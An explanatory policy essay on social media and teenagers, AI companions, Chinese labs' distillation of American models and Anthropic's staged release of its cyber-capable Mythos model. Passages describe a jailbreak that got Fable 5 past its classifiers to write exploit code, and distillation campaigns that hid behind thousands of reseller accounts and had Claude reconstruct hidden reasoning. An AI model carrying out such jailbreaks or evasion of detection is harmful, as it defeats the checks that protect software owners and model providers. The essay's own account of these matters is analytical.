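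All these experiments remove one person from a platform while everyone else stays. Someone who gives up Facebook for six weeks still votes for politicians who tailor their messages to it and reads newspapers that compete with it. Harris's account of polarisation is about these effects on society as a whole. He argues that extreme people post more often and that their posts spread further, so everyone comes to believe the country is more divided than it is. The experiments can't rule this out, but they are evidence against the simpler idea that Facebook's feed was making its users much more hostile. Harris offers no measurement of the wider effect to justify the word "radically".

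### The dispute over teenagers

The case that social media does serious harm is strongest for teenagers. Haidt and Rausch, who say they are making the case for the prosecution, ask whether social media is safe for adolescents and whether it caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety that began in many Western countries in the early 2010s.

On safety, their best evidence is of direct harm. In Instagram's survey of its own users, 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. In a Pew Research Center survey, 25% of American girls and 14% of boys said social media harmed their mental health. But 74% of teenagers also said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives.

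The evidence on depression is more contested. Haidt and Rausch cite a review of 32 experiments, with 5,544 participants, in which cutting back on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an improvement of only 0.088 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Other researchers reanalysed Ferguson's data and found that cutting back made people feel worse, by 0.175, in experiments lasting less than a week, but better, by 0.156, in longer ones. Haidt and Rausch think the short experiments mostly measured withdrawal.

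In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, Ferguson (2026) replies that time on social media predicts almost nothing about young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, argues that teenagers' mental health troubles come first and lead them to use social media differently. Haidt and Rausch accept that this sometimes happens, but say most good studies that track teenagers over time also find that heavy use predicts later depression.

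Two newer results support different sides. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 young adults in total. Telling some of them to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day didn't improve their mental health, but most of those given a limit exceeded it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that instructions fail than that using less social media would make no difference. *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports on a *JAMA Pediatrics* study suggesting that cutting back may help young adults who already have symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the average effect can be small even if the effect on vulnerable people is larger.

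Small differences between these estimates matter a great deal across a whole population. Haidt and Rausch calculate that if young adults cut back on social media for two weeks, about a third fewer would be clinically depressed. On the questionnaire they use, about 7.7% of people score low enough to indicate probable depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the average gain in well-being in the experiments they cite, the figure would fall to 5.0%. If scores rose by only 0.06, as in the large Facebook experiment, it would fall to 6.8%, a drop of about a tenth. The calculation also assumes that everyone benefits equally.

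Neither estimate comes mainly from young teenagers, the group people worry about most. Haidt and Rausch think that puberty makes children more vulnerable and that a few weeks away can't reveal all the harm done by years of heavy use. That is plausible but hard to test. Social media clearly exposes many teenagers to serious harm and probably worsens the average user's mood a little. It is still uncertain how much of the rise in teenage mental illness it caused.

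### What America gained

Harris leaves out what America gained from social media. Meta took in more than $160 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising. Thousands of engineers at social media companies learned to run software for billions of people and to predict what each would click on, which was an early commercial use of machine learning. Researchers at Facebook created PyTorch, which many AI companies now use to build their models, and Meta spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres. Social media therefore contributed directly to America's lead in AI. Facebook, with nearly three billion users, also gave an American company influence over public debate in countries without a comparable platform of their own.

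But revenue is a poor guide to how much people benefit. Haidt and Rausch describe a study in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram, though they were willing to pay to leave if most other students on their campus left too. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) concludes that many people use social media because others do, and would be better off if everyone used it less. A company can earn billions from a product that many of its users wish didn't exist.

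Social media probably made America richer and more capable by the measures that defence planners and companies use, while leaving many of its people somewhat worse off. Harris would call that weakness, and he may be right if a country's strength is judged by the health of its society.

### Whether China did better

China also adopted social media quickly. It blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Chinese companies launched their own platforms, including Tencent's WeChat in 2011 and ByteDance's Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in 2016. China's internet firewall protected these companies from American competition, which helped ByteDance become strong enough to win users in the United States. China succeeded as a latecomer more because its market was protected than because it was cautious.

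The limits on children came later, in 2021, when the government restricted under-18s to an hour of online gaming a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and Douyin limited under-14s to 40 minutes a day. No experiment shows whether these limits made Chinese teenagers healthier, and their mental health also depends on exams, family life and other factors.

Australia's experience shows that age limits are hard to enforce once children already use a product. Since December 2025, its law has required the major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Researchers followed 408 adolescents from before the ban until three months after it began, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). More than 85% of the under-16s were still using the platforms, some through fake or borrowed accounts. Three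 months is a short time, and enforcement may improve.

China can enforce limits more strictly because people have to register online accounts with their real identity. The same system lets the police trace what adults write. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues on WeChat about a new illness, which turned out to be Covid-19. Censorship that delays such warnings also weakens a country, and limiting teenagers' screen time doesn't make up for that. America could copy the protections for children without the censorship, but it would need a way to check ages without identifying everyone to the government.

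### AI companions and young people

Harris thinks America is repeating its mistake with *AI companions*, chatbots that people treat as a friend or partner. They are already common. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). A survey in 11 countries by the Christian organisation Young Life found that more than a third of young people had an AI companion. Most of those who had one found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

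Young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. AI may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have been more likely to want an AI friend. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so more than three-quarters of those who had used AI as a companion must have had one too.

*do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's summary of the research, describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. The study found that people who used social chatbots more became lonelier, and that lonelier people turned to chatbots more. In short experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Both findings could be true if a chatbot comforts people in the evening but gives them less reason to call a friend.

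Some experimental evidence supports that explanation, though it concerns general AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI, half for two weeks and the rest for one day. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, saw more people in person, and spent no less time working. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, though nearly a third of the participants had dropped out by then.

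This result is surprising because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done. Some said that without it they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. An AI assistant can apparently leave people lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have asked a person, even if it doesn't act like a friend. The benefit of stopping was greater for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not for those who used AI for more hours a day.

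Zhao and colleagues found no change in overall mood, but a study of this size would probably miss an effect as small as Facebook's. We also can't infer from the results what would happen to a 14-year-old who gave up a romantic chatbot. The evidence of severe harm to children comes mainly from individual cases. Harris's organisation has advised on three, including those of a 14-year-old who had formed a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI and a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. Both boys died by suicide. Cases like these can't show how often chatbots contribute to such deaths, but a single case can be enough for a company to know that its product responded dangerously to a child in crisis.

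### Rules for human-like AI

China is deploying AI in this way too, contrary to what Bremmer told Harris. AI Plus promotes emotional companionship, and people in China already use generative AI widely. But the Chinese government wants to control these products closely. In December 2025 its internet regulator proposed rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage the user's emotions. The draft would require services to tell users to take a break after two hours, hand the conversation to a person if a user talks of suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. It would also ban content that endangers national security, which would extend censorship to private conversations with a machine.

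California has chosen some of the same protections. Its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must take measures to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be children. At least every three hours, they must remind those children that they are talking to AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Trump's planned federal override of state AI laws is supposed to exempt child safety rules, so laws like California's might survive it.

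The reminders are probably the weakest part of both sets of rules. In the experiments Dolan describes, most of the young adults who were supposed to cut back exceeded much stricter limits. Liability may do more, because it gives a company a financial reason to find dangerous responses before a child does. It also leaves the company free to choose how to fix them.

### Slower release or better rules

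The history of social media gives little support for slowing the release of AI in general. Social media's average effects on adults are small, China also moved quickly, and the evidence does not suggest that launching the same products later would have made them safer. This history also has no bearing on how fast companies should develop new AI models or deploy them in factories.

There is a good case for product rules and for adopting them early. Once all of a teenager's friends are on a platform, leaving it means losing touch with them, and Australia is finding it hard to remove children who already have accounts. AI companions may be easier to regulate now, while most young people have never used one. If younger teenagers were kept off AI companions, companies would lose some users and revenue, but no laboratory or armed service would be delayed. China seems unlikely to gain much from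 the difference.

A delay is useful only if somebody studies the product in the meantime. Facebook opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006 before it admitted the general public. That gave researchers an unusually good chance to compare colleges that had it with those that didn't, but economists didn't publish the comparison until 2022. They found that students' mental health had worsened after Facebook arrived.

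## DeepSeek, distillation and how a rival catches up from released models

A company's rivals also study the products it releases. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built to compete with OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download the weights. Investors around the world sold technology shares because they feared cheap Chinese models would threaten companies such as Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

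R1 showed that a Chinese company with limited chips could come close to the best American models within months. DeepSeek also explained that it had used *reinforcement learning*, giving the model problems with answers that a computer could check and rewarding it for getting them right. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting this work to peer review, so American companies could learn from R1 too.

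### What R1 cost

The roughly $6 million that many people took as the cost of building a frontier model like R1 covers only the final training run of V3, the general model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumes a rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek said that this excludes earlier research and experiments. Renting the 2,048-chip cluster for a full year at the same price would have cost about $36 million, not counting staff. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

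R1 still took relatively little computing to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates in a footnote that it took about a tenth as much as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. The mistake was to compare the cost of one Chinese training run with an American company's whole budget.

The NSA, CISA and FBI raised another objection to the $5.6 million figure in a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026. They said it was misleading because it excluded the cost of data that DeepSeek had taken from American models. DeepSeek says that it didn't train R1 on rivals' outputs, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek R1 is now a peer-reviewed AI model*. The agencies list GPT-4o among the models that they say DeepSeek copied for R1 and V3, and it was available early enough to have been used. They also list GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1, so part of the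 list can apply only to later versions of R1 or V3.

### How one model learns from another

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and saves the answers. The developer discards the bad answers and trains a weaker model to predict the good ones, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weaker model gradually starts to give similar answers to new questions.

A model's reasoning is the most useful text to copy because it shows how to reach an answer, but American companies hide most of it from users. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek worked around this by giving Claude finished answers and asking it to write out reasoning that could have led to them. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can be used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

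DeepSeek's own experiments show how well distillation can work. It trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on R1's outputs and tested them on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
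| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The large copy kept most of R1's ability on these tests, but the small one lost more than half. Distilled models may also do worse on subjects that the copied answers didn't cover.

Anyone who pays for access to a publicly available model can collect such answers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but Chinese labs can buy access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request, such as one for a careful analysis of some data with the reasoning shown, may look innocent. Anthropic says it can recognise copying when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on such a request.

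A company can make copying harder by checking customers' identities or limiting their use, but this also makes the product harder for honest customers to use. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described the same trade-off between easy access and preventing misuse in general.

### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more. The think tank SCSP, which Eric Schmidt founded, collected the figures in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*:

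| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

These are Anthropic's own counts. Alibaba's exchanges took place over about six weeks, an average of more than 600,000 a day. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours it had switched nearly half its requests to that model. Releasing a model sooner can therefore give an American company's rivals better training material almost immediately.

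On 16 April 2026 the House Select Committee on China held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), which the committee published the same day, accused China of extracting American models' abilities through "industrial-scale fraud". According to Just Security, OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and hid where their requests came from.

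The security agencies went further in September, accusing six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of how they develop AI and saying that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

### Replies from China and from sceptics

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as common practice, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. It defended the practice more than it disputed the details. Anthropic says it traced accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff, and other American companies report similar campaigns.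 These reports give good reason to believe that large-scale copying took place.

It is much less clear how much the copying helped. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert looked at Anthropic's February figures and thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make a noticeable difference. If each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together gained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert thought that was enough to improve a model meaningfully in the later stages of training, but he didn't think it was crucial, or that anyone could easily translate the benefit into months of progress.

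In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert also doubts that Fable 5 affected Kimi K3, because too little time passed between the two releases. He expects distillation to matter less as companies rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) makes a similar argument from experience at the AI company Zyphra. DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model without any examples from a teacher model, which was less efficient but worked. Beren adds that Chinese companies could pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies pay American ones, but copy models mainly because it is cheaper.

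Cutting off access would raise Chinese companies' costs but not stop them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs such as Moonshot most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

### Five ways a lead shrinks

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is one of five ways China can catch up. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI, which has made the most careful attempt to estimate how much distillation matters, tentatively guesses that it makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

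Chinese companies can also learn from published ideas, from researchers who change jobs, and from seeing that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. But Epoch AI doubts that learning from others makes up for a tenfold gap in computing power, because a company that knows exactly what to do may still need three months to train a model, and because American companies can copy Chinese ideas too.

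Stealing a model's weights would be the quickest way to catch up, because the thief would have the whole model. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). In the best-documented recent case, a court convicted a former Google engineer in January of stealing more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and related systems, rather than model weights. How much China has gained from stolen weights, if anything, is not publicly known.

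More is known about how Chinese companies get chips. Alperovitch (2026), who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the April hearing about three smuggling cases. One involved servers worth about $2.5 billion, another involved at least $160 million in chips, and the third involved 400 older chips. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server's price, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly three-quarters of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, because American law restricts selling the chips but not using them remotely. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way in South-East Asia.

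China's own research is the hardest to measure. Chan told the hearing that distillation doesn't fully explain the quality of Chinese models. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, have published new designs that need less memory and computing to handle long texts. The House Select Committee on China concluded that China couldn't have a competitive AI industry without stolen model capabilities and foreign equipment, chips and memory. Both views could be right, since even good researchers need chips.

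The timing suggests that distillation only partly explains how Chinese labs narrowed the gap. SCSP estimates that the American lead on Epoch AI's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November. The security agencies trace the copying campaigns back only to late 2024, though some may have started earlier. Most of the catching up therefore came before the known campaigns, and the gap widened during their first year, though it might have widened more without them.

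Holding back a release would reduce the copying of outputs and delay the spread of some ideas, but it would not reduce weight theft, chip smuggling or Chinese research.

### When a release pays for itself

Suppose an American company can sell a new model to everyone or only to selected customers. Selling to everyone brings in $1 billion a month until a Chinese rival matches the model, and $400 million a month after that, because the rival charges less. Selling to selected customers brings in $300 million a month. The rival needs nine months to catch up if it can't use the model and six if it can. Once the rival catches up, the company no longer has a reason to restrict sales, so it sells to everyone.

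| Choice | Months until the rival catches up | Revenue in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Selected customers | 9 | $3.9 billion |
| Public release | 6 | $8.4 billion |
| Public release, most copying blocked | 8 | $9.6 billion |

An ordinary public release earns an extra $4.5 billion and shortens the lead by three months. It is worthwhile if each month of lead is worth less than $1.5 billion beyond the sales already counted. The company may place no extra value on the lead, while the government may care a great deal about staying ahead in cyberwarfare. If the government valued each month at $2 billion, it would want the company to restrict sales, but the company would still want to release the model publicly.

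If most of the copying is blocked, public release earns $5.7 billion more than restricted sales and shortens the lead by only one month. Release is then the better choice unless a month of lead is worth more than $5.7 billion. The company could also spend the extra revenue on research, and if that brought its next model forward by more than a month, the release would lengthen the lead.

Competition at home weakens the case for holding back a model. If a second American company sells one that is almost as good, the Chinese rival can copy that instead, and the first company gives up revenue while barely slowing the rival. The number of months lost is also the least certain figure in the example. If it is as small as Lambert's argument suggests, releasing a model will usually benefit the country as well as the company.

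### Anthropic's plan for a longer lead

America could also lengthen its lead by slowing China down. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, up from an estimated four to nine months in late 2026, and China doesn't match the latest of them until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China deploys AI faster than America does, and cheap Chinese AI wins customers around the world.

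Anthropic thinks policy will decide between these outcomes. It wants the US government to prevent smuggling, limit Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres and tighten controls on chip-making equipment. It also wants more exports of American AI and a law that makes unauthorised distillation clearly illegal.

The argument depends on Chinese labs being short of chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Companies also need chips to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods, so a shortage makes it harder for Chinese researchers to find ways to manage with fewer chips. Executives at leading Chinese labs say that a lack of chips is holding them back.

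Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, since a developer that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing its lead. But nothing in the plan would make American companies spend the extra months on safety, and they would still be competing with one another.

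Anthropic also wants democracies to adopt AI faster, so its plan isn't simply an alternative to speed. The plan's proposals partly conflict, because each new foreign customer for American models or data centres is another possible route for copying outputs or renting chips. Exporting more AI would therefore require stricter checks on who is using it.

### Self-reliance and self-interest

Chan raises the most serious objection to export controls, that they spur China to make its own chips. Chan told the hearing that Chinese manufacturers aim to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the machine that makes the most advanced chips, though commercial use is probably years away.

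Anthropic replies that Beijing began its largest chip programmes years before the controls, and that these programmes have not closed the gap. It also cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

Chan and Anthropic agree that the controls slow Chinese AI in the short term. They differ more about the long term, so whether the controls are worthwhile depends largely on when AI will matter most. If AI transforms economies and armies by 2028, as Anthropic expects, delaying China by a few years could be worthwhile even if the controls lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If the benefits come from decades of spreading AI through the economy, as Jeffrey Ding's theory predicts, that trade-off looks much worse.

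Washington also can't enforce the controls alone. China's imports of chip-making equipment rose from $10.7 billion in 2016 to $51.1 billion in 2025, while the American share fell from 23% to 9%, according to Alperovitch. The Netherlands and Japan would have to restrict their sales too.

Another objection is that Anthropic would profit from its own advice. It competes with the companies it wants Washington to restrict, and in its preferred version of 2028 Chinese companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. China's commerce ministry says America's real aim is to protect a monopoly. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its claims, especially about distillation, where much of the evidence comes from its own records. Its claim that a chip shortage holds China back is easier to trust because Chan and Alperovitch, who don't sell AI models, say the same.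 Chan nevertheless thinks most of Washington's effort should go into improving American AI.

### Giving models away

Denying China chips does less to stop it winning users abroad, since people can run open-weight models on their own chips. A follower also loses less than the leader would by releasing its weights. Moonshot gives away a model that American companies can already beat, whereas an American company that published its best weights would give up its whole lead.

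Chinese models have gained users even in the United States. Chan reports that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot's licence allowed this, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid other companies to use their models' outputs this way. An American developer may therefore find it easier to learn from a Chinese model than from an American one.

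Anthropic argued in May that businesses still preferred closed models, that investors doubted whether Chinese labs could make money from open ones, and that the labs had begun keeping their best models closed. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July is strong evidence against the last point. The doubts about money are more convincing, because people who download a free model owe its maker nothing and can replace it whenever they like. To gain lasting influence, Chinese companies probably need to sell those users something else, such as the cloud services that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are already expanding in emerging markets.

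American companies will find it hard to win these customers just by releasing new models sooner. A business that wants a cheap model it can modify and run on its own machines gains little from a better closed model. American companies could offer open models of their own, but the better those models were, the more they would help Chinese companies catch up.

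## Claude Mythos and the effects of holding a release back

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to sell it to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic feared attackers would misuse it. The company chose a *staged release*, in which selected users, such as cyber defenders, get a model first and the public gets it later or never. Anthropic was competing with other American companies and with Chinese labs only months behind, so the case gives some idea of what a leading company loses by waiting and what defenders can do with the time.

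### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general coding ability, because a model that can understand and change complicated software can also find its mistakes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, also sees such skills as a by-product of general progress. Other companies were therefore likely to reach the same level just by building better coding models.

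Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access to the model. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but offered up to $100 million in free use. It also gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source software security.

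In early June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic thought a successful attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

### What defenders fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners that owned the faulty code could often fix it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks issued a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

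Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly, partly because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the open-source flaws that its models have found, and a message on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded the figures for May:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
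| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate they would need nearly four years to patch the flaws already reported. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, since Anthropic's count misses some patches, and more than 3,200 of the reports went out without an independent check and may include false alarms.

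In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic now publishes details of a flaw once the period for fixing it privately has ended, and these details show that Mythos deserves less credit for some repairs than the count implies. The security company VulnCheck found several cases in which a patch came out before Anthropic reported the flaw. In one, the company AISLE had already found and fixed the flaw, which was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

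Too few people were available to check and repair code. By November Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, and found that 94% of those were real. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks because they were working on their own code. For many organisations, having staff free to make repairs mattered more than having the best model.

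### One model sold in two versions

Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public, less than three months after withholding Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. A small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

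Fable's main safeguard is a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check a user's request and the model's answer for signs of hacking. If they find any, they block the answer and a weaker model replies instead. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past what they allow would still not reach anything dangerous. Programmers complained about the refusals, but they could use the model for most other work.

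Anthropic has kept this arrangement. In November it offered Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through verification programmes. On some kinds of work, the safeguards reduce performance only slightly. In a test of scientific research described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

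### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's best models. The government's letters and the companies' statements show that the order covered only foreign nationals and lasted 18 days, and that restrictions on OpenAI's models began before it ended. The newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) is broadly right about these events, but it describes the government as pulling Anthropic's models off the market for 20 days and only then restricting OpenAI's.

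Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models on sale.

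The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order didn't keep these capabilities from China, because a Chinese company's model already had them.

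On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

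Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have this kind of power. Under his proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, qualified outsiders would test every frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block models that failed. Anthropic still supported such a power after the order, but wanted a law that set out a fair process and technical standards. The June letter included no details of the danger and no standard that Fable 5 had failed to meet.

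Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a system for rating jailbreaks. Ratings would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would presumably have scored low on the first criterion.

### Whether using a model is an export

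Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it tell a company privately that a licence is required where there is an unacceptable risk of helping a hostile country's military intelligence.

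Both provisions apply to exports, and it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The user never receives the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. The rule on military intelligence covers only particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the order also applied to Canadians and Britons.

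The government's best answer may be that foreigners can extract a model's abilities by distilling it, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. A skilled programmer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its original code, yet under the regulations, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export.

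On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The dispute also matters for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, because the Commerce Department might be able to restrict those rentals too if its reading of the law were right.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies received the model on 26 June. OpenAI's executives said they sent the White House a list of customers and received feedback, but couldn't say how the White House made its decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

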